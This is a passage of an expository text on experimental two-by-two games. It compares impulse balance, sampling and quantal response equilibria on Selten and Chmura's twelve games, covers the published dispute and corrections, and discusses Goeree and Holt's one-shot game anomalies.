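These formulas apply to any completely mixed two-by-two game in which Row's better reply to Left is Up and Column's better reply to Up is Right. Relabelling the rows puts any other completely mixed game into this form.

In Game 1 they give 0.068 for Up and 0.580 for Left, while Nash equilibrium gives 0.091 and 0.909, so the large difference is in Column's behaviour. (The 2008 article prints 0.088 for Up, but that doesn't follow from its own formula.)

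Neither player is optimising at the impulse balance probabilities. Column earns an average of 8.93 from Left and 8.68 from Right, but chooses Right 42% of the time. If Column instead chose Left 95% of the time, Up would give Row an average of 9.5 and Down 9.05, so a best responder would always choose Up. A player who balances impulses would choose Up only half the time, because the rare but painful payoff of 0 creates as strong an impulse as many small missed gains.

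The theory also predicts an own-payoff effect. In Ochs's game with a prize of 9, it gives 75% Up and 25% Left, as does Luce's rule with μ = 1.

Selten and Chmura offer only an informal argument that behaviour will move towards balance. They also note that the concept can be extended to larger games in more than one way. In *Generalized impulse balance*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2014) tried one extension on 26 games with three actions per player. The extension's predictions were closer to the data than those of Nash equilibrium in every game.

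### Best response to seven observations

In *action-sampling equilibrium*, players optimise against a small sample. Each player recalls seven choices by people on the other side and picks the action that would have earned the most against them, tossing a coin if there is a tie. In equilibrium, the resulting choices have the same frequencies as the choices players sample from. Selten chose the number seven because of George Miller's well-known psychology paper on the limits of short-term memory.

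Suppose a Row player in Game 1 recalls six Lefts and one Right. Up would have earned 60 against this sample and Down 64, so the player chooses Down. Only a sample of seven Lefts makes Up better, by 70 to 63. In the same way, Column chooses Left only after recalling seven Downs. The equilibrium conditions are therefore

p = q⁷

q = (1 − p)⁷,

and the solution is 5.7% Up and 66.4% Left. The randomness comes entirely from the luck of the sample. If Column chose Left 10 times in 11, as in Nash equilibrium, about half of all Row players would recall seven Lefts and choose Up, far more than the 9% that Nash equilibrium requires.

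Since a sample can contain only whole numbers of Lefts, small changes in payoffs often have no effect on the prediction. Raising Row's payoff for Up against Left from 10 to 10.6 leaves it unchanged. At 10.7, six Lefts are enough to make Up the better choice, and the prediction jumps to about 9% Up and 53% Left. A real population is unlikely to react so abruptly, if only because people surely differ in how much they remember.

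### Drawing conclusions from a sample

In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) let players use a sample to estimate how the whole population behaves, and then respond to that estimate. Players may take the sample at face value or combine it with prior beliefs, so a player who sees seven Lefts need not conclude that everyone always chooses Left. The only requirement is that seeing an action more often raises a player's estimate of how common it is.

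They mainly study large populations in which an action becomes more costly as more people take it, such as driving to work. In one example, a person's benefit from the action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the cost is the fourth power of the share of people who take it. In Nash equilibrium, 72% take it. Suppose instead that each person observes one other person and assumes the share in the population equals the share in this sample. Those who see someone take the action expect a cost of 1 and stay away, while the others expect no cost and take it. The equilibrium share is then one half, or 60% with two observations.

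Salant and Cherry prove that fewer people take the action than in Nash equilibrium when its cost rises at an increasing rate with the number who take it, and people's estimates of that number are right on average. This is because overestimating the number raises the expected cost by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

This effect disappears in a two-by-two game because expected payoffs are linear in the other side's frequencies. Only the average of a player's estimate matters, so players who take their samples at face value behave as in action-sampling equilibrium. But prior beliefs can change the result. Suppose players in Game 1 start by treating every frequency of the other side's actions as equally likely, and update by Bayes' rule. Even after seven Lefts in seven observations, Row's estimate for Left is only 8/9, or 88.9%. Up is the better choice only if that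 estimate exceeds 90.9%, so Row never chooses it. Similarly, Column does not choose Left even after seven Downs. Play therefore settles at Down and Right, although Column would earn 9 instead of 8 by choosing Left.

Players could also choose the sample size themselves. In *Sequential Sampling and Equilibrium*, Goncalves (2020) assumes that observations are costly and that players decide when to stop sampling. The theory predicts both what people choose and how long they take, and it accounts for the own-payoff effect without assuming that people make mistakes.

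### Trying each action several times

In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) built an equilibrium theory in which players try each action the same number of times, each time against a randomly chosen opponent, and then adopt the action that earned more. Someone new to a town might choose a route to work this way. Players don't need to know the payoff matrix or even that they have an opponent. In equilibrium, the share of players who adopt an action equals its share among the choices that players meet in their trials. Selten and Chmura call this *payoff-sampling equilibrium*. They use six trials of each action, the number that best fits their data, and break ties with a coin toss.

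In Game 1, a Row player might try Up six times and meet Left each time, for a total of 60. If the player meets four Lefts and two Rights in six trials of Down, those trials earn 36 + 20 = 56, so the player adopts Up. With one Right among the trials of Up, their total would have been 50 and the player would have adopted Down. The equilibrium is about 7% Up and 64% Left, close to the action-sampling prediction.

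The two kinds of sampling can still lead to quite different behaviour. An action sampler compares how both actions would have done against the same seven opponents, while a payoff sampler tests each action against a different set of opponents. A payoff sampler may therefore reject a better action because it happened to test that action against less favourable opponents. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example with three actions in which people regularly choose dominated ones.

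As the number of trials grows, behaviour in any game with a single Nash equilibrium approaches that equilibrium, but people may earn less. Suppose both actions pay 0 against Top, while against Bottom, Top pays 2 and Bottom pays 1. With one trial of each action, 59% of people choose Top and the average payoff is 0.66. With very many trials, nearly everyone discovers that Top is at least as good as Bottom, and the average payoff falls towards zero.

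### What happens when a constant is added

Selten and Chmura's Game 7 is Game 1 with 4 added to both of Row's payoffs in the Right column and to both of Column's payoffs in the Up row. These additions don't change either player's best responses.

| Theory | Game 1: Up, Left | Game 7: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9%, 91% | 9%, 91% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 7%, 88% | 7%, 88% |
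| Action-sampling equilibrium | 6%, 66% | 6%, 66% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 7%, 64% | 6%, 69% |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 7%, 58% | 10%, 63% |

As in the altered stag hunt, the constant cancels when a player compares two actions against the same behaviour by the other player, so the first three predictions stay the same. For example, if an action sampler recalls two Rights, both actions gain 8 points against that sample.

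For a payoff sampler, the constant doesn't cancel because the two sets of trials may include different numbers of Rights. In Game 7, a Row player who meets six Lefts when sampling Up, and four Lefts and two Rights when sampling Down, still earns 60 from Up but now earns 36 + 28 = 64 from Down, so the same encounters now lead the player to choose Down instead of Up.

The impulse balance prediction changes because the constant alters how far payoffs fall below the security level. Row's security level is still 9, but Up now yields 4 against Right instead of 0, so the loss shrinks from 9 to 5 and the impulse towards Down falls from 9.5 to 7.5. Column's security level rises from 8 to 9, which turns a payoff of 8 into a loss and doubles the impulse towards Left. Without the extra weight on losses, the theory would predict the same behaviour in both games, because the ordinary foregone payoffs are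 identical.

Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes the quantal response prediction, unless the noise parameter changes too, but doesn't change the other theories' predictions. With a single trial of each action, payoff sampling depends only on the ranking of the payoffs. Risk aversion then has no effect on behaviour, because it changes how much people value each payoff but not which of two payoffs is higher.

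### The weight on losses

Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that a loss counts twice. Selten and Chmura call the theory parameter-free because they did not adjust any number to fit the twelve games, but a different loss weight would change its predictions. The table shows how the predictions change for Game 1 and for the safe and risky game of Goeree and colleagues, in which Right is Column's risky choice.

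| Weight on losses | Left in Game 1 | Right in the safe and risky game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 58% | 36% |
| 3 | 63% | 27% |

With double weight, impulse balance predicts 36% Right and 50% Up in the safe and risky game. These predictions are close to the observed 35% and 47%, even though nothing in the theory was fitted to those data. But all of Column's predicted caution comes from the extra weight. Without it, the theory predicts that Column will choose the risky option slightly more than half the time, as a risk-neutral player would in Nash equilibrium.

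Selten and Chmura chose to give losses a weight of two before running the twelve games, so they did not estimate it from those data. However, data from two similar pilot games had helped to select the theory, because the version with extra weight on losses fitted them better than the version without it. Counting one impulse for the foregone payoff and another for the loss gives some support for the weight of two, but nothing in that argument requires the two impulses to be equally strong.

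Selten did not always count losses double. Goerg and Selten (2007), in *Experimental Investigation of a Cyclic Duopoly Game*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market, where a firm that stayed out never learned what it would have earned. They argued that the information gained by entering was a reason to enter, which cancelled the extra reason to avoid a loss. Their predicted rate of entry into an occupied market was therefore 73%, compared with 65% if losses counted double. The argument is plausible, but there is no reason for the value of information to cancel the extra weight exactly. The best sample size for payoff sampling also changed, from six to five, so neither the double weight nor the sample size looks like a constant of human behaviour.

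A fair comparison should therefore allow every theory to include loss aversion. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment on Selten and Chmura's article, describe loss aversion as "hardwired" into impulse balance equilibrium. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in their reply, still call the concept non-parametric. That is accurate if a parameter means a number estimated from the data, but giving losses a weight of two is still an assumption.

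## Selten and Chmura's twelve games and the dispute over them

Selten and Chmura designed their experiment to compare Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium, the two sampling equilibria and impulse balance on equal terms. Earlier researchers had mostly tested only Nash and quantal response equilibrium, and had often fitted a new noise parameter to each game. Each game has only two frequencies to predict, so a parameter fitted to that game can account for about half of what a theory has to explain. Selten and Chmura therefore allowed each theory at most one fitted parameter for all twelve games. In their 2008 article, impulse balance came first and quantal response equilibrium barely beat Nash, but this ranking was partly due to calculation errors.

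### Six games and their partners

The 864 subjects were students in Bonn, mostly of economics or law. Each of the 54 sessions had 16 students, who were split without their knowledge into two separate groups of eight. In each group, four students played Row and four played Column, and they played a single game for 200 rounds with random matching. After every round they saw what the other player had chosen and earned. They could not take notes. A point was worth 1.6 euro cents, and students earned about €24 for up to two hours.

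This produced 108 independent groups, twelve for each of Games 1 to 6 and six for each of Games 7 to 12. Nobody played more than one game, so experience from one game could not carry over to another.

Games 1 to 6 are constant-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every cell (18 in Game 1). Such games leave no room for cooperation. Selten and Chmura wanted this because many subjects in a pilot game had reported trying to cooperate. They made the other six games by adding constants to the first six, as they did to turn Game 1 into Game 7. Each new game has the same best responses as its constant-sum partner.

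According to Selten and Chmura's 2005 working paper, the two payoff differences that determine a player's best responses always add up to 11, so all the Nash probabilities are multiples of one eleventh. The games cover a wide range of these probabilities but mostly avoid those near one half, where every reasonable theory predicts the same thing.

The table gives the percentages of Up and Left, averaged over groups.

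| Games | Nash: Up, Left | Constant-sum game: Up, Left | Partner: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 9.1, 90.9 | 7.9, 69.0 | 14.1, 56.4 |
| 2 and 8 | 18.2, 72.7 | 21.7, 52.7 | 25.0, 58.6 |
| 3 and 9 | 27.3, 90.9 | 16.3, 79.3 | 25.4, 82.7 |
| 4 and 10 | 36.4, 81.8 | 28.6, 73.6 | 36.6, 69.9 |
| 5 and 11 | 36.4, 72.7 | 32.7, 66.4 | 33.1, 65.2 |
| 6 and 12 | 45.5, 63.6 | 44.5, 59.6 | 43.9, 60.4 |

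The 2008 article gives 19.8% for Up in Game 3. The 16.3% above comes from *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012), which uses the same data.

In all twelve games, column players chose Left less often than Nash equilibrium predicts. The equilibrium predictions are more accurate for row players, with an error of more than eight percentage points only in Game 3.

### The published ranking

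Selten and Chmura scored the theories by the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. In Game 1, Nash equilibrium misses the average frequency of Up by 0.012 and that of Left by 0.219, which gives 0.012² + 0.219² = 0.048. They calculated this distance for each group, averaged it over the groups that played each game, and then averaged the results over the twelve games. No theory could score zero, because groups playing the same game behaved differently. Even a theory that predicted the average of every game exactly would have scored 0.0059.

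The published distances average 0.0096 for impulse balance, 0.0101 for payoff sampling, 0.0118 for action sampling, 0.0276 for quantal response equilibrium and 0.0320 for Nash equilibrium. Selten and Chmura found no statistically significant difference between payoff sampling and either impulse balance or action sampling. But these three newer theories fit the data clearly better than the two older ones, even in the constant-sum games, where one might expect Nash equilibrium to do best.

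Quantal response equilibrium made almost the same predictions as Nash equilibrium. Selten and Chmura had estimated λ, the inverse of the noise parameter μ, at 8.84, which implies very few mistakes. They noticed that this was high and suggested that it was because a single λ had to fit many different games.

### The correction

Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in their 2011 comment, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. They corrected several errors and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fit worst, while the other four theories fit about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg accepted the corrections in their reply, and the two original authors said they deeply regretted the mistakes.

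The largest change is to quantal response equilibrium. At λ = 8.84, it predicts 7% Up and 88% Left in Game 1, and solving the logit equations gives the same numbers. But the squared distance is smallest when λ is about 1.05, which is a μ of just under one point. The prediction for Game 1 is then 4% Up and 64% Left, much closer to the observed 8% and 69%. So there was no need to explain the high λ by the variety of games.

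Action sampling also fits better in the corrected calculations. Selten and Chmura had reported a best sample size of seven, which matched Miller's limit on short-term memory, but the best size is now twelve. That is too large to support the argument from short-term memory, although people could still form a rough impression of twelve rounds without remembering each one.

Impulse balance hardly changes. The wrong value that the 2008 article prints for Up in Game 1 makes little difference to its overall score.

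The next table gives each theory's typical error in percentage points. The error is the square root of the average squared distance between the prediction and average behaviour in a game, so it leaves out differences between groups. The last three columns use λ = 1.05, samples of twelve for action sampling, the published predictions for payoff sampling and the corrected predictions for impulse balance.

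| Theory | As published | Corrected, all games | Constant-sum games | Partner games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Action sampling | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Payoff sampling | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Quantal response | 14.7 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Nash | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

Over all twelve games, the best four theories are within about one percentage point of each other, so the original claim that quantal response equilibrium fails in comparison with the newer theories doesn't hold. But the overall averages hide a difference between the two sets of games, since impulse balance does worse than the other three theories in the constant-sum games and better in the partner games.

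Selten, Chmura and Goerg make a similar point in their reply. Brunner and his colleagues had objected to the assumptions behind the significance test in the 2008 article, so Selten and his co-authors use a permutation test instead. For each of the 108 groups, they subtract one theory's squared distance from another's. If the two theories were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. A computer therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one.

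By this test, all four theories beat Nash equilibrium in both sets of games. Impulse balance is significantly better than either sampling theory in the partner games and significantly worse in the constant-sum games. Both sampling theories beat quantal response equilibrium overall, and impulse balance beats it in the partner games. No comparison favours quantal response equilibrium over any of the other three. But Selten and his co-authors count differences as significant up to the 10% level, and they admit that the test does not strongly separate the four theories. They think it would be an exaggeration to say there is no difference, which seems fair, but the differences are small compared with the gap between all four theories and Nash.

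### What the added constants did

Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and action sampling each predict the same behavior in both games of a pair, so any real difference between the two games counts against all three.

Row players chose Up more often in five of the six partner games, and the average increase over all six pairs was 4.4 percentage points. Impulse balance predicts an average increase of 5.3 points and payoff sampling an increase of 1.0. Impulse balance is closer to the observed average, but it predicts the individual pairs poorly. Its largest predicted increases are 8.6 points in Game 8 and 6.6 in Game 12, where the actual changes were +3.3 and −0.6. The largest actual increases were 9.1 points in Game 9 and 8.0 in Game 10, where it predicts 2.7 and 4.5.

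Column's behaviour is even harder to explain. The share choosing Left fell from 69% in Game 1 to 56% in Game 7, but both theories that predict any change predict an increase. Random variation between groups is unlikely to have caused the fall, because the standard error of the difference is at most three or four points.

| | Game 1: Up, Left | Game 7: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 8%, 69% | 14%, 56% |
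| Impulse balance | 7%, 58% | 10%, 63% |
| Payoff sampling | 7%, 64% | 6%, 69% |
| Action sampling | 9%, 70% | 9%, 70% |
| Quantal response | 4%, 64% | 4%, 64% |

One possible reason is generosity. In Game 7, Column gives Row 4 extra points by choosing Right, and Row gives Column 4 extra points by choosing Up. In Game 1, by contrast, any points one player gives the other come out of the giver's own payoff. If each player counts a tenth of the other's payoff as their own and λ stays at 1.05, quantal response equilibrium predicts that Left falls from 62% in Game 1 to 55% in Game 7, a little over half of the observed drop. But it also predicts slightly less Up in Game 7, whereas people chose Up more often, so this simple kind of generosity helps explain only the change in Column's choices.

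Another possible explanation is the dislike of inequality that Tavoni added to quantal response equilibrium. In Game 1, if Row chooses Up and Column chooses Right, Row gets 0 and Column gets 18. This is the most unequal outcome and the only one that gives Row less than the guaranteed 9. It therefore gives a Row player reason to avoid Up whether they dislike being behind or dislike losses.

### How much of the success is loss aversion?

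Impulse balance counts losses double, and the other theories in the 2008 comparison don't. Brunner and his colleagues tested how much this matters with Game 4 of Goeree and colleagues, the game in which both players have a safe and a risky action. (Selten and Chmura have their own Game 4, which is a different game.)

Both players can guarantee 160 cents in the safe and risky game, so impulse balance halves everything above that. Row's payoffs from the safe action become 180 and 160, and those from the risky action 265 and 10. After playing safe against Left, Row feels an impulse of 85 towards the risky action. After playing risky against Right, Row feels an impulse of 150 towards the safe one. Column's impulses have the same two sizes. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. The impulses balance when

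pq × 85 = (1 − p)(1 − q) × 150

(1 − p)q × 85 = p(1 − q) × 150.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives p/(1 − p) = (1 − p)/p, so p is one half. Then q/(1 − q) = 150/85, and q is 0.64. People chose Up 47% of the time and Left 65% of the time, so the prediction is off by three percentage points for Up and one for Left.

None of the other four theories came close when Brunner and his colleagues applied them to the money payoffs. When they applied quantal response equilibrium and the two sampling theories to the loss-adjusted payoffs, all three did slightly better than impulse balance. For example, quantal response equilibrium with a μ of 40 cents predicts 47% Up and 66% Left. Its slight advantage means little, because it has a fitted parameter and impulse balance doesn't. But the result shows that loss aversion and ordinary mistakes are enough to explain play in this game without the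 theory of impulses.

The same game can't show whether players were averse to losses or simply to risk, because both motives lead to almost the same Nash equilibrium. They also explain the results equally well once the theory allows for mistakes.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg reply that if loss aversion were the whole explanation, it should also help the other theories in the twelve games. But counting losses double makes the predictions of Nash equilibrium and both sampling theories significantly worse. It makes no significant difference overall for quantal response equilibrium, because it worsens the fit in the constant-sum games and improves it in the partner games.

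Game 1 shows why allowing for loss aversion can make predictions worse. Row can get 0 by choosing Up, while Down guarantees 9. If that loss counts double, Row needs to be more confident that Column will choose Left before Up is worth choosing. The Nash equilibrium frequency of Left, which keeps Row indifferent, therefore rises from 91% to 95%. Under action sampling with samples of twelve, the predicted frequency rises from 70% to 80%. People chose Left 69% of the time.

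Impulse balance, however, fits much worse without the double weight. It underpredicts Left in all twelve games, and its typical miss rises from 6.0 to 12.7 percentage points. That would rank it fourth, ahead of Nash equilibrium but well behind quantal response equilibrium.

Brunner and his colleagues are right that impulse balance owes much of its success to loss aversion, and Selten and his co-authors are right that adding loss aversion does not generally improve a theory of these games. Together, these findings weaken the case that people really count losses double, because if they did, one would expect the correction to help theories based on more than one idea of how people decide. The correction may just offset impulse balance's tendency to predict too little Left. But the twelve games can't rule out that people are loss averse and that errors in the other theories hide it.

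In the four Caltech games, no payoff counts as a loss, so loss aversion plays no part. Impulse balance makes the same predictions for these games as Luce's rule with μ = 1, so it also predicts Left well but overstates Up.

### Fixed numbers and fitted ones

Brunner and his colleagues argue that fixing the loss weight leaves the theory with no free parameters, which is convenient for theorists but makes it less suitable for empirical work. Selten and his co-authors disagree, arguing that a theory without adjustable parameters makes a clear prediction before anyone collects data, while a fitted theory can only organise the results afterwards.

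They point out that the fitted parameters vary widely. Across the data sets and versions that Brunner and his colleagues analysed, λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, the size of the action sample from 1 to 12, and that of the payoff sample from 1 to 6. These numbers are hard to regard as constants of human behaviour. When λ is 0, players choose each action with probability one half. Quantal response equilibrium can do no better than this in the safe and risky game unless it includes risk or loss aversion.

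Part of the variation in λ comes only from units. The best μ is about one point, or 1.5 euro cents, for the twelve games and about 40 US cents for the safe and risky game with loss aversion, a ratio of roughly 26 to 1. But the payoffs in the safe and risky game are also much larger. As a share of the largest loss from a single wrong choice, μ is about 10% for the twelve games and 27% for the safe and risky game, a ratio of less than 3 to 1.

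The noise parameter λ is quite stable within the twelve games, at about 1.1 for the constant-sum games alone and 1.0 for their partner games. A λ fitted to the first six games would have predicted the other six almost as well as one fitted to those six directly. It is harder to carry λ over to experiments with different payoffs, subjects and numbers of rounds. Selten, Chmura and Goerg add that the other data sets are small, with only eight independent groups in the Caltech experiment, so estimates from them are less reliable. They suggest that a future theory might derive the parameters from the structure of a game or from people's cognitive abilities.

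### How people might get there

All five theories describe where behaviour settles but not how it gets there. Chmura and colleagues therefore tested four learning models, two of them new, on the same data.

In *impulse-matching learning*, a player keeps a running total for each action. After every round, the player adds the difference between the two payoffs to the total for the action that would have paid more, whether or not they chose it. Losses again count double. The player then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching the other player and 0 otherwise, and the other player chooses Left 70% of the time. The totals will approach a ratio of 70 to 30, so the player will also choose Left about 70% of the time, although always choosing it would pay more.

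If the frequencies stop changing, this process ends where impulse balance predicts. The 2008 article had offered only an informal argument that behaviour moves towards balance.

The other new model is *action-sampling learning*, in which a player draws a random sample of the other side's past choices each round and plays the best response to it. Chmura and colleagues compared both new models with reinforcement learning and with *self-tuning EWA*, which also gives weight to the payoffs the player would have received from other choices. They simulated groups of eight computer players for 200 rounds, running each game 500 times with each model.

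Impulse matching came closest to the average human frequencies, followed by action sampling. In Game 1, where people chose Up 8% of the time and Left 69%, impulse matching produced 6% and 57%, action sampling 10% and 71%, and reinforcement learning 12% and 35%. Self-tuning EWA stayed near 50-50 for both players, and its squared distance from the human frequencies over all games was 18 times that of impulse matching.

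The ranking was different when Chmura and colleagues predicted each person's next choice from what that person had actually experienced. Self-tuning EWA did best across the 864 subjects and impulse matching came second. Only these two models beat the simple rule of predicting every choice from the overall frequencies. Both results can hold because simulated players learn from other simulated players, so a slightly wrong model generates a misleading history and its errors can build up over 200 rounds. Predictions of a real person's next choice always start from the correct history.

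Impulse matching is the only model that does well in both tests, and it has no fitted parameter. Its success is good evidence that payoffs people have just missed affect what they do next, but the double weight on losses helps here too. Chmura and colleagues found that this weighting improves impulse matching and reinforcement learning but makes action sampling and self-tuning EWA worse.

The experiment's feedback probably suited this kind of learning. To feel an impulse, a player has to know what the other action would have paid, and subjects could work that out from the matrix and the other player's choice. Quantal response equilibrium and payoff sampling require less information, because a player can estimate the value of each action from the payoffs it has brought. A natural way to distinguish the theories would therefore be to run the same games but show subjects only their own payoffs.

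### A new refit

In October 2026 the twelve games were the first test of another theory. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, combine tolerance for mistakes with Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately recommends one to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying. Their theory allows some gain from disobeying, up to a limit they call slack, and selects the pattern of play within that limit that is closest to uniform randomness.

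They measured fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of the four cells are exact and grows as the prediction gets worse. The new theory averaged 0.0040 over the twelve games, and quantal response equilibrium averaged 0.0093.

This comparison heavily favours the new theory, because it has a separate slack for each of the four actions in every game, while the four cell frequencies contain only three independent numbers, since they must add up to one. Quantal response equilibrium had one λ per game. A simpler version of the new theory with one slack per game gives a fairer test. Its average divergence is 0.0072, which is still lower than 0.0093, but it fits better in only six games. Quantal response equilibrium fits better in five, and one is a tie.

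It is also unclear why a theory of correlated choices should apply here, since players met at random and received no recommendations. Some correlation would appear in the data anyway, because Zhao and colleagues averaged groups that behaved differently. Slack limits only the gain from switching actions, so the theory makes the same prediction for both games in a pair unless the researcher fits a different slack to each. The theory can therefore describe the effect of the added constants but does not explain it.

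Zhao and colleagues also had six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, play the twelve games. Both theories fitted play between the models much worse than play between people, with average divergences of 0.235 and 0.243. The researchers calculated their human-AI results by multiplying the separate choice frequencies of people and models, so these results are not evidence of how people play against AI.

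## Games played once: cheap mistakes, secure options and beliefs

Players who meet for 200 rounds can learn what to expect from each other, but in one-shot play they have to guess. Goeree and Holt studied one-shot play in *Ten Little Treasures* using pairs of games. In one version of each game, people behaved roughly as Nash equilibrium predicts. In the other version, Goeree and Holt changed the payoffs, and the prediction failed badly. According to the theory, the change should have had either no effect on behavior or a very different effect from the one they observed.

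The players were University of Virginia students in groups of ten. They first played a different game for ten rounds with changing partners, then played several games once each. In most cases the same people played both versions of a game, with other games in between, and the order alternated across groups. Each version usually had 25 pairs, so one person's choice changes a percentage by four points. Students earned about $35 on average for a two-hour session.

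The *traveler's dilemma* illustrates the method. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also pays the other a penalty R. Claiming one cent less than the other player is always profitable, so both claim 180 in the only equilibrium, whatever the penalty. Close to 80% of players claimed 180 when R was 180, and about as many claimed 300 when R was 5.

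Games like this help to explain two-by-two games, even though they have more than two actions, because most of the choices fall on two of them. Suppose players could claim only 180 or 300. With R = 180, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the low claim earns 360 instead of 300 against a high claim and 180 instead of 0 against a low one. With R = 5, it is a stag hunt, in which the high claim earns 300 instead of 185 against a high claim but 175 instead of 180 against a low one. The high claim is therefore better if there is more than a 4% chance that the other player makes it too.

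### A secure option that nobody should need

In the next game, x is either 0 or 400 cents.

| | Low | High | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | x, 40 |
| **High** | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

A risk-neutral Column should never choose Secure. Secure guarantees 40 cents, while either Low or High alone could pay nothing, but tossing a coin between Low and High gives Column an average of 45 cents if Row chooses Low and 90 if Row chooses High. Without Secure, the players face a two-by-two coordination game in which High is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. The value of x doesn't affect this reasoning, because Row can receive x only if Column chooses Secure.

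With x = 0, 96% of Row players and 84% of Column players chose High, and 80% of pairs coordinated on it. With x = 400, only 32% of pairs coordinated on High, 16% coordinated on Low, and more than half failed to coordinate.

The article also reports that 64% of Row players and 76% of Column players chose High when x was 400. These figures can't all be right, because with those shares at least 40% of pairs would have coordinated on High. Even 40% would be half the rate in the other version, so the effect is large either way.

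Row's temptation explains this fairly well. Suppose Row is sure that Column won't choose Low. With x = 0, High is then Row's better choice if there is any chance that Column will choose High. With x = 400, that chance has to be above 69%. A Column player who expects Row to give in to the temptation should choose Low. An option that hardly anyone should take can therefore disrupt coordination, because each player has to consider what the other thinks about it.

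### The column that belongs to no equilibrium

Goeree and Holt took their next game from the economist David Kreps, who had tried a version with large hypothetical payoffs on several graduate students. The third column, which Goeree and Holt call Non-Nash, is also the column player's safe choice.

| | Left | Middle | Safe | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
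| **Bottom** | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

The two equilibria without randomization are Top with Left and Bottom with Right. In a third equilibrium, both players randomize and Column uses only Left and Middle. Column does not play Safe in any of them. If Column were certain to choose Safe, Row would choose Bottom, and Column would then earn 10 cents more from Right than from Safe.

| Version | Top | Left | Middle | Safe | Right |
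|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 24% | 8% | 68% | 0% |
| 300 added to every payoff | 84% | 24% | 12% | 64% | 0% |
| Bottom and Right pay 350, 400 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 84% |

(For the original version, the article prints 26% for Left, but the shares would then add up to 102%.)

Column players had good reason to choose Safe. Given what Row players did in the original version, Safe earned 30 cents, while on average Middle lost about 1 cent, Left lost 46 and Right lost 157. Safe has the highest average payoff whenever the probability that Row plays Top is between about 3% and 90%. Column players who were unsure what Row would do could therefore choose Safe without being risk-averse or confused.

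Safe is not an equilibrium choice because Right is available, although nobody chose Right in the original version. Without Right, Bottom with Safe would be a strict equilibrium. If Column could choose only between Left and Safe, that equilibrium would even be risk dominant, because the product of the deviation losses is 5,600 for Bottom with Safe and 4,000 for Top with Left. Nash equilibrium excludes Safe because Column could gain 10 cents by switching to Right when Row chooses Bottom. It does not take into account the 280 cents Column would lose from that switch if Row chose Top.

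Goeree and Holt added 300 cents to every payoff to test whether Column players were just avoiding the three columns that could lose them money. The share choosing Safe hardly changed, so the prospect of losing money can't be the main reason. The test doesn't rule out loss aversion around a guaranteed payoff, because the guarantee also rises, from 30 to 330 cents.

### The price of effort

In the *minimum-effort game*, two players each choose an effort level, a whole number from 110 to 170. Each earns the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. If c is between 0 and 1, any effort level that both choose is an equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone loses c for each unit of effort they add, or 1 − c for each unit they cut.

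Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't predict how c affects effort. But when c was 0.1, most of the 50 players chose efforts at or near 170, and when it was 0.9, most chose the lowest possible effort.

With only the highest and lowest efforts available, this is a stag hunt in which Hare pays a fixed amount.

| | Against 170 | Against 110 |
|---|---|---|
| **170, c = 0.1** | 153 | 93 |
| **110, c = 0.1** | 99 | 99 |
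| **170, c = 0.9** | 17 | −43 |
| **110, c = 0.9** | 11 | 11 |

The tipping point equals c, so it is 10% in the cheap version and 90% in the expensive one. Risk dominance predicts the outcome of both. But the result is less useful for separating theories, because high effort can also lose money when c is 0.9, and aversion to losses would then have the same effect.

### Trusting someone to avoid a two-cent mistake

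Another pair of games has only two choices for each player, who move one after the other.

| | Agree | Punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 80, 50 | 80, 50 |
| **Risky** | 90, 70 | 20, 10 |

If the first player chooses Safe, the game ends. After Risky, the second player chooses between Agree and Punish. Punish would lower the second player's payoff from 70 to 10, so the first player should expect Agree and choose Risky. Reasoning from the end of a game back to its beginning is called *backward induction*. In this version, 84% of first players chose Risky, and every second player who got to move chose Agree.

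In the other version, Punish pays the second player 68 cents instead of 10, so choosing it is still a mistake but costs only 2 cents. The share of first players who chose Safe rose to 52%. Of the twelve who chose Risky, three faced a second player who chose Punish.

Risky is the better choice for a risk-neutral first player only if the chance of Punish is below one in seven. The observed rate was one in four, so the cautious first players were right, although that rate comes from only twelve decisions. When Goeree and Holt multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of the mistake at 2 cents, 80% of first players chose Safe.

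Second players may have chosen Punish on purpose. For 2 cents, they could go from being 20 cents behind the first player to being 48 cents ahead. But Risky didn't hurt them, so they had nothing to retaliate for. In a similar game where Risky did hurt them, Goeree and Holt found more punishment when punishing cost 2 cents. Whether first players feared envy or carelessness, they had to consider how much the second player would lose by choosing Punish.

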